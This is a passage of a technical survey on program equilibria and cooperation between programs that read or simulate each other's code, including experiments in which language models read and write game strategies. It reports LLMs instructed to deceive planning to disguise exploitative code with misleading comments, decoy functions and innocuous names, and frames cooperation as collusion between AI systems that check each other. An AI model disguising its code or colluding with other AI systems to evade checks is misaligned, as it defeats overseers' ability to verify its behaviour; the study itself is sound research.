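Suppose Column's program runs Row's, which runs a second copy of Column's, and that copy cooperates outright. This chain works like a repeated game between tit-for-tat players.

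| Round | What happens in the chain | What tit-for-tat does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The simulated copy of Column's program cooperates outright | Cooperates in the first round |
| 2 | The simulated copy of Row's program copies round 1 | Copies the other player's last move |
| 3 | Column's real program copies round 2 | Copies the other player's last move |

Only the last round affects the players' payoffs. The probability that round t is the last is ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹, which is also round t's weight in the average payoff of a repeated game with a discount factor of 1 − ε. The expected payoff from one real meeting in the base game therefore equals the average payoff in that repeated game.

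This also gives the condition for equilibrium. If Row's program cooperates with probability c, Column's cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)c. Raising c by a small amount costs Row that amount and gains him 5(1 − ε) times as much. Row should therefore always cooperate if

**1 − ε ≥ 1/5,**

which is the threshold for δ in the repeated game. Any ε up to 4/5 is low enough. At ε = 0.05, a player whose program always defects averages only 1.25.

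Extra spaces in the code make no difference to this program, since it responds only to behaviour. Disguising its code doesn't help a defector either, because the simulated program receives the same input as the real one and so can't cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real meeting. A program that could tell when it was running inside a simulation would escape this check, just as it would escape black-box testing.

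The ε-grounded program also cooperates with some programs of a completely different design. One of these cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and defects otherwise. Oesterheld shows in his 2022 note that this program cooperates with the ε-grounded program. The ε-grounded program either cooperates outright or copies its opponent, so it cooperates whenever the proof-based program does. A proof that the ε-grounded program cooperates would make the proof-based program cooperate, and the ε-grounded program would then cooperate too. According to Löb's theorem, a result in logic, if one can prove that a statement is true whenever it is provable, then the statement is provable. The proof therefore exists, and both programs cooperate.

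A more cautious program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent defects against unconditional defectors with at least some probability θ. The ε-grounded program does so with probability 1 − ε, so PrudentBot defects against it if θ is greater than 1 − ε.

These programs are "robust" only in an informal sense. In Filan (2026), *49*, an AXRP podcast interview, Oesterheld says that many people find the idea compelling but nobody has turned it into a formal solution concept like Nash equilibrium. It isn't clear, for example, how severely a program should punish an opponent that cooperates 95% of the time.

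### How far simulation reaches

The same method turns other strategies for repeated games into programs. With probability ε, the program makes the strategy's opening move, and otherwise it runs the opponent and responds as the strategy would. Oesterheld proves that these programs inherit properties of the original strategies. One simulation shows only the other player's last move, so the method works for generous tit-for-tat but not for grim trigger, which depends on the whole history, or win-stay lose-shift, which also depends on the player's own last move.

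It can also fail with more than two players. In a three-player game, each program would have to run two others, each of which would run two more. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) show in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that this process may never end. By their formula, it would finish only about 5% of the time if ε were 0.05.

In their solution, each program draws a random number at the start that fixes its round in the imagined repeated game. In the first round it makes its opening move. In a later round it runs all the programs, including itself, but changes their random numbers to place them in earlier rounds, so the simulations can go no deeper than the number drawn. The program has the full history of the imagined game, so it can follow grim trigger or any other strategy. It also has to store its results, because otherwise it would repeat the same simulations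 so often that its expected running time would be infinite for small ε.

If the programs share a source of random numbers, they all draw the same round, and together they reproduce a repeated game with a discount factor of 1 − ε. Cooper and colleagues use this to carry over the folk theorem from repeated games. For any number of players, any feasible payoffs that give each player more than his minimax payoff are equilibrium payoffs if ε is small enough. A low ε takes the place of patience, so the result holds even if the players care only about their single meeting.

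Without shared random numbers, each program draws its own round. Row's program could then defect with some probability in a way that is the same in every simulation. The others detect this with at most the same probability, and their detection is independent of whether Row's real program defects. They may therefore punish him when he has cooperated or cooperate when he has defected. This doesn't matter in the base game, because each player's action always has the same effect on payoffs. Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for all games with this property, including those with more than two players.

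In other games it can matter a great deal. In one of their examples, three pirates divide 30 gold pieces and get 10 each if all cooperate. A pirate who defects alone gets 14 and leaves the others with nothing, but the other two can stop him if both hire a lawyer, and then everyone gets 9. Suppose the first pirate's program defects three-quarters of the time. Each of the others reacts at most three-quarters of the time and can't coordinate with the other. Sometimes only one of them hires a lawyer, which doesn't stop the defector, and sometimes both hire lawyers when he has cooperated. He averages 10.75, more than the 10 he would get if all cooperated. The others could defect instead of hiring lawyers, but he would still average about 10.66.

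Cooper and colleagues prove that programs that learn about each other only by simulation cannot sustain full cooperation among the pirates without shared random numbers. Tennenholtz's programs can sustain it because they compare program texts, which lets them detect any deviation with certainty. Which outcomes simulation can reach in general remains an open question.

Running the other program more than once sometimes helps, just as reading the same code again did. In another of their examples, one player has 3 dollars and can keep them or send them to a second player, which doubles them to 6. The second player can keep all 6 or return 4. Suppose the first player's program runs the second player's once and sends the money only if that run returns 4. The second player can then average 2.25 instead of 2 by being greedy a quarter of the time. If the first program requires a fair result in two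 independent runs, he can't gain by being greedy. Running his program twice is easy because it doesn't run anything itself. When both programs simulate each other, extra runs multiply at every level, so the programs again have to control how deep the simulations go.

### When programs misread their simulations

These results assume that a program reads the results of its simulations correctly. The following calculation, which doesn't come from the papers, drops that assumption for the ε-grounded program. Suppose each program misreads the result of its simulation with probability η, whether the result is cooperation or defection. A program could make such errors if, for example, its copy of the other program were slightly out of date.

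Let x be the probability that a program cooperates when both players use this design. It cooperates outright with probability ε. Otherwise, it cooperates if the simulated program cooperated and it read this correctly, or if the simulated program defected and it misread this. So

x = ε + (1 − ε)[x(1 − η) + (1 − x)η],

and solving for x gives

**x = [ε + (1 − ε)η] / [1 − (1 − ε)(1 − 2η)].**

At ε = 0.05 and η = 0.01, the programs cooperate about 86% of the time, and the players average 4.45. As ε approaches 0, cooperation falls toward 50%, the same rate as between two tit-for-tat players in a long noisy game.

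By comparison, two programs that read each other's text once, with a false-alarm rate of 1%, average 4.96 under the unforgiving code. Simulation does much worse because the chain contains 19 simulations on average, and an error in any of them reverses every later result until another error reverses it back. The programs can therefore retaliate repeatedly within the chain, even though the players meet only once.

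A higher ε prevents this. With probability ε, an ε-grounded program skips the simulation and cooperates, even if the simulation would have shown a defection. Its ε is therefore also its generosity, and the formula for x is the same as for two generous tit-for-tat players with g = ε.

| ε | Simulations on average | Cooperation between two such programs | Average payoff | Payoff of a program that always defects against one |
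|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 999 | 52.4% | 3.10 | 1.05 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 66.8% | 3.67 | 1.10 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 86.2% | 4.45 | 1.30 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 96.3% | 4.85 | 2.04 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 99.0% | 4.96 | 3.53 |
| 0.79 | 0.27 | 99.7% | 4.99 | 4.96 |

*Each program misreads 1% of its simulations.*

The highest ε that still deters defection satisfies 5(1 − ε)(1 − 2η) = 1, which gives about 0.796 here. In the base game, players who expect each other to use this design should therefore choose a much higher ε than they need to make the chain stop. But a high ε lowers a player's average payoff against an unconditional defector, from about 0.94 at ε = 0.05 to about 0.21 at ε = 0.79.

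### Strangers who see each other's records

Heller and Mohlin (2018), in *Observations on Cooperation*, model players who observe actual past play rather than simulated rounds. Members of a very large population meet a new partner in every round. Before playing, each player sees a random sample of k actions that the partner took against other people.

As in a program game, the two partners do not play each other again, and the sample gives each of them noisy evidence about the rule the other follows. But players are not bound to a program, so they punish only if it is in their interest. A defector also goes unpunished in the current round and loses only when later partners see what he did. The model assumes that players are very patient and act only on what they see about their current partner.

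Heller and Mohlin also add a few committed players, who follow fixed rules regardless of how much they earn. This change undermines the older explanations of cooperation among strangers. One relied on a single defection spreading through the whole population, so one player who always defects would end cooperation. Another relied on belief-free equilibria, in which a partner's record doesn't help predict what he will do next. Once some players are more likely to defect than others, a bad record is evidence about the partner, and players are usually no longer indifferent between cooperating and defecting.

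How players respond to this evidence depends on the payoffs. Heller and Mohlin rescale the payoffs so that mutual cooperation gives each player 1 and mutual defection gives each player 0. A player who defects on a cooperator gets 1 + g, and the cooperator gets −l. The gain from defecting is then g against a cooperator and l against a defector.

If g is greater than l, defection is most tempting against a partner who is likely to cooperate. Players then prefer to defect on people with good records and cooperate with people who have bad ones, so an unconditional defector gets the best treatment of all. Heller and Mohlin prove that everyone defects in the only equilibrium, however many actions players see. (This requires a mild condition, which ensures that the committed players don't all behave exactly like everyone else.)

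If g is less than l, defection is most tempting against a likely defector, so players want to punish a bad record. Cooperation can then be stable if players see at least two actions. If they see only one, g must also be at most 1. Universal defection is always an equilibrium too.

When players observe two or more of a partner's past actions, there is essentially one way to sustain full cooperation. Players cooperate if the sample contains no defections, defect if it contains two or more, and defect with some probability between 0 and 1 if it contains exactly one. Generous tit-for-tat, by contrast, forgives repeated defections as readily as isolated ones.

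Subtracting 1 from each payoff in the base game and dividing by 4 gives g = l = 0.25, which puts the game exactly on the border between the two cases. In the original payoffs, defecting gains 1 whatever the partner does, so a player has no reason to predict a partner's next move from his record. Heller and Mohlin mention g = l as an exception to the failure of the older mechanisms and cite a 2016 paper by Dilmé.

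A slight change in the payoffs can determine whether cooperation is stable. If defecting on a cooperator earned a payoff of 6.1 instead of 6, everyone would defect in the only equilibrium. If the exploited cooperator got −0.1 instead of 0, cooperation could be stable. The base game's simplicity caused no problems for programs that commit to a response in advance, but it makes the game a poor guide to how uncommitted players would use a stranger's record.

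A simple calculation estimates how often players should punish a single defection in a game just on the cooperative side of the border. On average, k later partners see any given action. If each of them defects with probability r after seeing one defection, a player who defects once gains 1 now and loses 5kr later. The gain and loss balance when r = 1/(5k), which is 10% when players see two actions (k = 2) and 20% when they see one (k = 1). A persistent defector does much worse when k = 2, because every partner then sees two defections and defects with certainty.

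### What a record should show

So far, players have seen only what the partner did. Heller and Mohlin also consider records that show something about the partner's past opponents.

| What players see about each sampled meeting | When cooperation can be stable | Base game |
|---|---|---|
| The partner's action | g < l | On the border |
| Only whether both players cooperated | g < (l + 1)/2 | Yes |
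| Both players' actions | g < (l + 1)/2 | Yes |
| The partner's action, but only if his opponent cooperated | Always | Yes |

*Players see at least two past meetings.*

The condition g < (l + 1)/2 means that a player who defects on a cooperator gains less than half of what the cooperator loses. In the base game the defector gains 1 and the cooperator loses 5, so the condition holds easily.

Sometimes a record shows only that a meeting went badly, as when two traders blame each other and nobody can check who is right. The meeting damages the victim's record as much as the defector's. Both players carry that record into later meetings, so if deterring defection requires partners to retaliate against it at least half the time, one bad meeting leads on average to at least one more. Defection then spreads until nearly everyone defects. When each retaliation hurts its target far more than a defection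 benefits the defector, as in the base game, players can retaliate less often, and the chain of retaliation dies out.

In some games, showing both players' actions is worse than showing the partner's action alone, even though it identifies the offender. If g is between (l + 1)/2 and l, cooperation can be stable when players see only the partner's actions but not when they also see his opponents'. Punishment is so frequent in these games that a player who defected on a cooperator was probably an ordinary player reacting to a bad record. A player who defected on a defector is then more likely to defect again than one who defected on a cooperator, so players have more reason to punish the one who defected on a defector. This removes the incentive not to exploit cooperators.

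The last type of record solves the problem by leaving out what the partner did to defectors. Players can then defect on a likely defector without harming their own records, and cooperation can be stable for any values of g and l.

The result for records that show both actions is less secure than the others. In an earlier draft, Heller and Mohlin (2015) used a different test of stability and found that in games with g < (l + 1)/2, the outcome depended on how the players who make mistakes behave. The 2018 version also assumes that players ignore their own past and the date. Without this assumption, full cooperation is still impossible if players see only actions and g exceeds l, but the rule described above may no longer be the only way to sustain cooperation in the other games.

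### Why witnesses tell the truth

Heller and Mohlin assume that accurate information about a stranger reaches his next partner. Usually somebody has to pass it on, and that person may have nothing to gain from doing so. Block and Levine show how reading another player's code can give that person an incentive to pass the information on.

In the paper's example, people live for three periods. A young person can give a gift to a middle-aged one. An old person, who met the middle-aged one a period earlier, can report whether he behaved well then. Reporting has a small cost c, and the old person won't live to benefit from it. Without readings, nobody reports, so young people have no reason to give.

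Now suppose that a young person gets a reading of whether the middle-aged one follows the agreed code, which includes a duty to report honestly in old age. Someone who intends to save himself the trouble follows a different code. He is therefore more likely to get a bad reading in middle age and miss out on a gift. Suppose a gift costs the giver 1 and is worth 5 to the receiver, the same amounts as for cooperation in the base game. Honest reporting is then worthwhile if

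4(q − p) ≥ c.

With p = 0.05 and q = 0.5, players report as long as doing so lowers their payoff by no more than 1.8. They don't need to wait for old age to find out who will shirk, because the reading covers a player's whole plan and not just past behaviour.

### A weak reading in a game with a deadline

Readings can do even more when the same two players meet repeatedly. In the ordinary repeated game, cooperation unravels from the end if the players know which round is last. Block and Levine show that a weak reading of the other player's code can prevent this.

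The first case has two rounds and no false alarms. The agreed code defects in both rounds after a bad reading and plays tit-for-tat after a good one. Two players who follow it each get 10 over the two rounds. A player who defects in both rounds gets 7 − 5q, which is always less.

The best deviation is to cooperate in the first round and defect in the second, when the other player can no longer retaliate. If the reading doesn't expose him, the deviator gets 5 + 6 = 11. If it does, the other player defects from the start, and he gets 0 + 1 = 1. On average he gets 11 − 10q, so he gains nothing if

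**q ≥ 1/10.**

A single round required a detection rate of at least 1/5. With two rounds, a player still gains 1 by defecting at the end, but if his plan is detected he loses 10 instead of 5, because he loses the benefit of the other player's cooperation in both rounds.

The same reasoning applies to T rounds. After a good reading, players use grim trigger, and after a bad one they always defect. A deviator who plans to defect only in the last round gets 5T + 1 if his plan goes unnoticed. If the other player gets a bad reading, the deviator gets 0 in the first round and 1 in each of the others, or T − 1 in total. The difference is 4T + 2, so the code is an equilibrium when

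**q ≥ 1/(4T + 2).**

The formula holds for two or more rounds. With a single round, the deviator defects immediately and gets 1 instead of 0 when the other player detects him, so the threshold is 1/5 instead of 1/6.

Repetition and readings thus complement each other. Grim trigger deters defection in every round except the last, so the reading only has to deter a last-round defection. The value of the earlier rounds also makes the reading's punishment much larger, so with 100 rounds a detection rate of 0.25% is enough.

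Block and Levine leave out false alarms here. Adding them, with the same code and independent readings, changes the picture considerably.

| Rounds | Detection rate needed, p = 0 | Detection rate needed, p = 0.05 | Average payoff per round, p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 24% | 4.80 |
| 2 | 10% | 15.9% | 4.71 |
| 10 | 2.4% | 11.2% | 4.63 |
| 100 | 0.25% | 9.9% | 4.61 |

*The columns for p = 0.05 extend Block and Levine's calculation.*

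In a long game, the required detection rate now approaches 2p − p² instead of zero. This is the probability that at least one of two honest players gets a false alarm. A single false alarm ends cooperation, because the other player then retaliates forever. Players who follow the code therefore lose nearly as much from false alarms as a deviator loses from detection, unless q is well above p.

If the reading is accurate enough to support cooperation in a single round, the players can avoid most of this loss by using it only in the last round. They play grim trigger until then and defect in the last round if the reading is bad. The required detection rate is again 24% at p = 0.05, but a false alarm now affects only one round. Over ten rounds the players average 4.98. Harsh punishment from the start is useful only when the reading is not accurate enough for this milder rule.

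### Making players punish on private signals

For games with private signals, Block and Levine preferred approximate equilibria to exact ones that depend on indifference, but an approximate equilibrium doesn't deter players from deviating for a small gain. Reading the code can deter them and turn approximate equilibria into strict ones, in which any player who deviates is worse off.

A small deterrent is enough to offset a small gain. Suppose nobody can gain more than 0.001 per round by departing from the agreed strategies, and a departure raises the chance of a bad reading by just one percentage point. If a bad reading leads to a punishment that lowers the average payoff from 5 to 1, a deviator expects to lose 0.04 per round, forty times the most he could gain.

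This also reduces the damage from false alarms. When the deterrent is stronger than necessary, players can use a random device to punish with only a very low probability after a bad reading. With p = 0.05 and q = 0.5, punishing after about 0.06% of bad readings is enough to offset a gain of 0.001, and false alarms then reduce the players' payoffs by far less than 0.001 per round.

Block and Levine's folk theorem builds on Fudenberg and Levine's 1991 result for approximate equilibria. The theorem requires that every departure from the agreed code raise the chance of a bad reading by at least some fixed amount, which can be very small but must not shrink as the game gets longer. Players must also be able to pass information to each other through their moves, even if another player tries to interfere. This condition always holds with two players. With three or more, detection must also run in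 only one direction between any two players, as in Block and Levine's one-round game with announcements.

Under these conditions, players who are patient enough can come as close as they like, in a strict equilibrium, to any payoffs that meet two requirements. First, the players must be able to hold one another, all at the same time, to payoffs no better than these. Second, if a player could gain by deviating from the actions that produce the payoffs, his deviation must change what someone else sees. In the base game, these payoffs include every feasible combination that gives each player at least 1, provided that the private signals about moves are informative.

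In the proof, players first use their moves as messages, so a player who has had a bad reading about someone can report it. After a report, play switches to an approximate equilibrium that is worse for the accused. Otherwise, the players go on to the agreed outcome. The punisher has a strict incentive to do his part, because failing to punish would itself be a departure from the code that another player might detect.

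The punishment must fall mainly on the guilty player. Fudenberg and Levine could let everyone suffer, because their players collect so much evidence about past moves that they almost never punish by mistake. But a reading of the code doesn't become more accurate as the game gets longer. If punishing also hurt the punisher a lot, he might prefer to ignore a reading that should trigger punishment and accept the small risk of being caught.

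The theorem applies even if inspecting the code has only a small chance of detecting a deviation, but that chance can't be zero, so the theorem doesn't cover perfectly disguised programs. Longer games let players choose more complicated programs, which have more places to hide a deviation, but the theorem assumes that the chance of detection never falls below a fixed minimum.

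## Experiments with programs and language models that read code

The theorems take the accuracy of an inspection as given. Experiments can show how well real programs and language models read each other's code, and how much information about each other they need before they cooperate.

*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) recounts a 2013 tournament in which hand-written programs received each other's source code before playing a Prisoner's Dilemma. Analysing the code was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code. A later tournament gave the programs a safe way to run their opponents instead.

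### A threshold in transparency

Duclaux and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing eight programs and proving in advance what each does against every other. Two ignore the opponent; one always cooperates and the other always defects. Four run the opponent against simple test programs and act on the result. The other two search for proofs up to a fixed length. DupocBot cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and CupodBot defects only if it finds a proof that its opponent will defect.

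A player gets 3 for defecting on a cooperator, 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and −1 for being exploited. Cooperating therefore lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3 (5 in the base game). Mutual cooperation represents collusion between AI systems that are supposed to check each other, so more cooperation is worse in this application.

When programs can identify their opponents exactly, full cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibrium outcomes. Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations in which programs that earn more than average become more common. All 1,000 randomly chosen starting populations reached full cooperation.

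They then gave each program vaguer information, a list of probabilities for the eight programs its opponent might be, with more weight on those similar to the actual opponent. "Behavioural" signals measured similarity by how often two programs act alike, and "syntactic" signals by how much of one program's code would have to change to turn it into the other. Each program worked out which of the eight it would cooperate with, and cooperated if their combined probability was at least α, its level of caution.

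Transparency ranges from 0, when a signal reveals nothing about the opponent's identity, to 1, when it identifies the opponent. At each level of caution, full cooperation was an equilibrium only when transparency was at or above a threshold.

| Caution (α) | Transparency needed, behavioural signals | Transparency needed, syntactic signals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
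| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

*Transparency varied in steps of 0.01.*

With behavioural signals and α = 0.8, every equilibrium led to mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared and every simulated population reached it, although mutual defection was still an equilibrium. Below the thresholds, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges with behavioural signals, where they cycled and both players cooperated in about 20% of meetings.

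The change is abrupt partly because the signals contain no random error, so a program either always cooperates with a given opponent or never does. In Block and Levine's example, cooperation also requires a minimum detection rate, but above that minimum the players' average payoff changes smoothly with the false-alarm rate.

Duclaux and colleagues calculate transparency as if a program received one random draw from its list of probabilities, but the program receives the whole list, which is enough to identify the opponent at any transparency above 0. The low thresholds therefore depend on the simple rule that these programs use to decide, and do not mean that programs can cooperate with almost no information.

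### Caution is not the opposite of generosity

Less caution and more generosity have different effects on the information programs need to cooperate, although the two seem similar. Less cautious programs can cooperate with less information in Duclaux and colleagues' experiment, while more generous programs need better information in Block and Levine's model. With p = 0.05 in the base game, programs that never forgive a bad reading need a detection rate of at least 24%, while programs that forgive half of them need at least 44%.

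This is because generosity applies after a reading has turned out bad, while caution determines which readings count as bad. Raising α is like making a program defect after fewer bad readings out of 100. The program then catches more defectors but also rejects more of the partners it should cooperate with.

At α = 1, this second effect makes cooperation impossible. Unless transparency is complete, each list leaves some probability on all eight programs. Every program except the unconditional cooperator would defect against at least one of the eight, so it never reaches the certainty needed to cooperate, even with a copy of itself.

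The experiment doesn't show how cautious a self-interested player would choose to be, because all programs in a run have the same α. A player can switch to another of the eight programs but can't submit a more trusting or more suspicious version of the same one. The published thresholds also begin at α = 0.5, so they don't show how far exploitation limits trust. At α = 0, the rule makes every program cooperate, including the one designed to defect.

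### Other programs and an open problem in logic

Duclaux and colleagues repeated the analysis with seven, ten and twelve programs, but only for full transparency. Full cooperation was an equilibrium outcome each time. Every simulated population reached it with seven and with twelve programs, and 97.5% did with ten.

The ten-program set includes a program that cooperates with everyone except DupocBot. Unconditional defectors earn 3 against this program, while DupocBot earns 0. As a result, some populations where DupocBot was rare stayed close to full defection for a very long time. Adding two more proof-based programs solved this problem, because one of them cooperates like DupocBot but the anti-DupocBot program doesn't defect against it. The set of available programs can therefore affect whether a population reaches a cooperative equilibrium. Nobody has tested whether the thresholds for partial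 transparency hold for other sets of programs.

The thresholds also depend on an unproved assumption about proof length. One of the eight programs, DBot, cooperates with any program that defects against an unconditional defector. DupocBot does, so DBot cooperates with it. But to prove that DBot will cooperate, DupocBot must prove that its own search for a proof of the defector's cooperation would fail. Logicians don't know whether such a proof can be short enough for DupocBot to find.

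The main results assume that it can't, so DupocBot exploits DBot. If it can, the two cooperate. With full transparency, the choice of assumption makes little difference, since 95.9% of simulated populations still reach full cooperation. With partial transparency, full cooperation is still possible when transparency is high, but there is no longer a single threshold. At higher levels of caution, cooperative equilibria also appear in some ranges of low transparency, disappear as transparency rises, and later return.

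### How accurately language models read strategies

Language models can read programs they have never seen. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested twelve models on 239 strategies from the Axelrod-Python library, which Knight and colleagues also used in their tournaments. The models read a strategy's code and predicted whether the strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against a player who always cooperates. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner ran the strategies to find the correct answers.

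A strategy's name or comments can reveal how it works, so the experiments also included a "masked" version of the code without comments or informative class names, and an "obfuscated" version that replaced nearly every name with a meaningless one.

| Model | Original code | Masked | Obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3, reasoning step by step | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
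| GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Mistral Small, reasoning step by step | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| Mistral Small, answering immediately | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |

*Share of strategies that each model classified correctly.*

The best models did only a few percentage points worse without the names, so they were not just recognising famous strategies by name. They might still have recognised the structure of strategies they had seen in training. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably do better.

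Models made more errors on the 85 strategies that involve chance. Some of these may be mistakes in the answer key rather than in the models' answers. A strategy that defects at random 5% of the time has about a 60% chance of cooperating in all ten rounds, and would then count as cooperative even though it doesn't always cooperate.

It is tempting to use these results as estimates of p and q, but an overall accuracy rate combines the two kinds of error. If a share s of the strategies is cooperative, then

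accuracy = s(1 − p) + (1 − s)q.

Many pairs of p and q give the same accuracy. Suppose that half the strategies are cooperative and a model classifies 88% of them all correctly.

| False-alarm rate p | Detection rate q | Accuracy | Average payoff in the base game with the unforgiving code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 88% | 5 |
| 0.12 | 0.88 | 88% | 4.52 |
| 0.24 | 1 | 88% | 4.04 |

Any of these readers would be accurate enough to sustain cooperation under Block and Levine's condition, but the players' loss ranges from zero to almost one point per meeting.

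Separate error rates for cooperative and uncooperative strategies would not be enough either. The test measures how a strategy treats an unconditional cooperator, but a player needs to know how the strategy will treat his own program. Tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation get the same result on the test, although only tit-for-tat retaliates. A program could also pass the test by cooperating with unconditional cooperators and defecting against anyone who forgives some bad readings.

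The strategies in the library were also not designed to mislead a reader, so the test can't measure the detection rate for well-disguised programs. Obfuscation makes the code harder to follow, but it doesn't hide the logic or make a defector look cooperative.

Finally, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's results don't show how often a model makes the same mistake each time it reads a program. Repeated readings would not help with such mistakes.

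### Language models that write programs for each other

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had copies of one language model, Kimi-K2, write programs to play against each other. Each program played a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and could read the opposing program's current code as it played. After each match, the models received the result and the opposing program, then wrote new programs for the next match. Each pair played ten matches, and the experiment had ten runs.

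Some copies were instructed only to maximise their score, others to maximise it as cooperatively as possible, and a third group was allowed to deceive opponents when that would raise their score. All three types generally scored highest against the cooperative type. The other two types exploited it only moderately, and the deceptive type did not score much higher than its opponents.

The programs analysed the opponent's code most in the first match and far less after that. The models soon settled on simple programs similar to tit-for-tat, which respond to the opponent's moves. Between matches, the models still used the opponent's code when writing their next program. GPT-4o classified fewer than 10% of the new programs as developed independently of the opponent's previous one.

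The models knew how many rounds and matches there would be, so backward induction predicts constant defection. But the experiment can't show how much of their cooperation was due to reading code, because they could also respond to each other's earlier moves over the ten rounds, and every group could see the code. A single-round game would separate the two explanations.

In simulated evolution among the three types, both the cooperative and the deceptive type were stable in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In a second game, players move around a grid to collect coins and can take coins that belong to the other player. The type that simply maximised its score took over in this game.

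The deceptive models sometimes tried to mislead the reader. In one run of the coin game, a model planned a program that would predict the opponent's next move and exploit it. It planned to disguise the program with harmless-sounding names, misleading comments and a decoy function that looked like a simple rule. The program it wrote still predicted the opponent's move but contained neither the decoy nor the comments, so a careful reader could have seen what it did. This example shows that models can think of such disguises, but it doesn't show how often the disguises succeed.

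### Learning to cooperate with similar players

Programs may not need to understand each other's code if they can tell how similar they are. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether neural networks can learn to use a noisy signal of their similarity. Each network produced a complicated output, and the payoffs depended on how close it was to a "cooperative" pattern and a "defecting" one. The results below add 6 to every payoff, so that full cooperation and full defection have the same values as in the base game.

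The networks took turns learning, each adjusting to increase its payoff against the other's current version. In 26 runs that started from random networks, they generally ended in mutual defection, with an average payoff of 0.74. This is slightly below 1 because the outputs didn't match the defecting pattern exactly. Learning fails because a network gains by cooperating with similar players only if its opponent already does the same. Against any other opponent, defection is best, so neither network learns to cooperate first.

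Oesterheld and colleagues then trained each network in advance to do well against both an exact copy of itself and randomly generated networks. This taught it to cooperate when the measured difference was small and to defect as the difference grew. When these networks learned against each other, 26 of 28 runs ended in partial cooperation. The average payoff over all 28 runs was 3.23, a little over halfway from mutual defection to mutual cooperation, and the two players' payoffs were almost equal.

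The networks cooperated almost fully after the advance training but quickly unlearned part of it once they trained against each other. Training against random networks prepares a network poorly for a trained opponent that resembles a cooperator but defects, and a network may learn to cooperate with opponents that are too different from it. The advance training used a signal without noise, and the main experiments used a single group of settings. They therefore don't show how cooperation changes as the signal gets noisier.

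An earlier experiment by Adrian Hutter in 2020, which Oesterheld and colleagues discuss, had a similar result for programs that simulate each other. Ordinary learning methods did not lead to cooperation, but methods that account for how the opponent will learn did.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) tests language models without any such training. Each model received a score from 0% to 100% for its similarity to the other player before choosing an action in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Most models switched to full cooperation at a score between 60% and 80%. GPT-4o chose fairly randomly at every score, and another GPT model always defected. A Claude model cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80% but never at higher scores.

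Most of these models behaved like the threshold policies in Oesterheld and colleagues' theory, but their incentives differed because the score was fixed before the model chose, so defecting could not lower it. The models may have reasoned that a similar player would make the same choice, or they may simply have been kinder to players like themselves.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had another model, DeepSeek-V3, write programs that judge similarity by searching the opponent's code. In each of ten runs, two separately written programs played 20 rounds. They cooperated in 85.5% of their moves overall, and in 305 out of 306 moves that followed a round of mutual cooperation. However, the instructions suggested starting cooperatively and falling back on rules such as tit-for-tat if the analysis was inconclusive. Two programs that did only this would always cooperate, so the high rate is weak evidence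 that DeepSeek-V3's programs recognised each other.

### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment seems to vary p and q directly in a program game. Duclaux and colleagues vary how vague the information is but don't introduce random errors. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner measure errors in reading code, but not how cooperation changes as those errors become more common.

Both studies also leave out most of the deviations a real player could try. A player in Duclaux and colleagues' experiment can submit only one of eight programs, none of which was written to exploit the way the others form their beliefs. Changing a single action in DupocBot's code would produce a program that always defects. A syntactic signal would give this program nearly the same list of probabilities as DupocBot, because their code would be almost identical, and the less cautious programs would probably cooperate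 with it. Adding it to the set could therefore raise the syntactic thresholds or remove the cooperative equilibrium. With behavioural signals, the new program would be harder to mistake for DupocBot, since the two act differently.

A direct test could use the base game and a computer that sends each program a signal of whether the other follows the agreed rule, with known error rates. Players could submit any program and revise it between partners. Block and Levine's condition predicts the detection rate below which cooperation should break down. Letting players try to disguise their deviations would then show how far they can push q below the detection rate for ordinary deviations.
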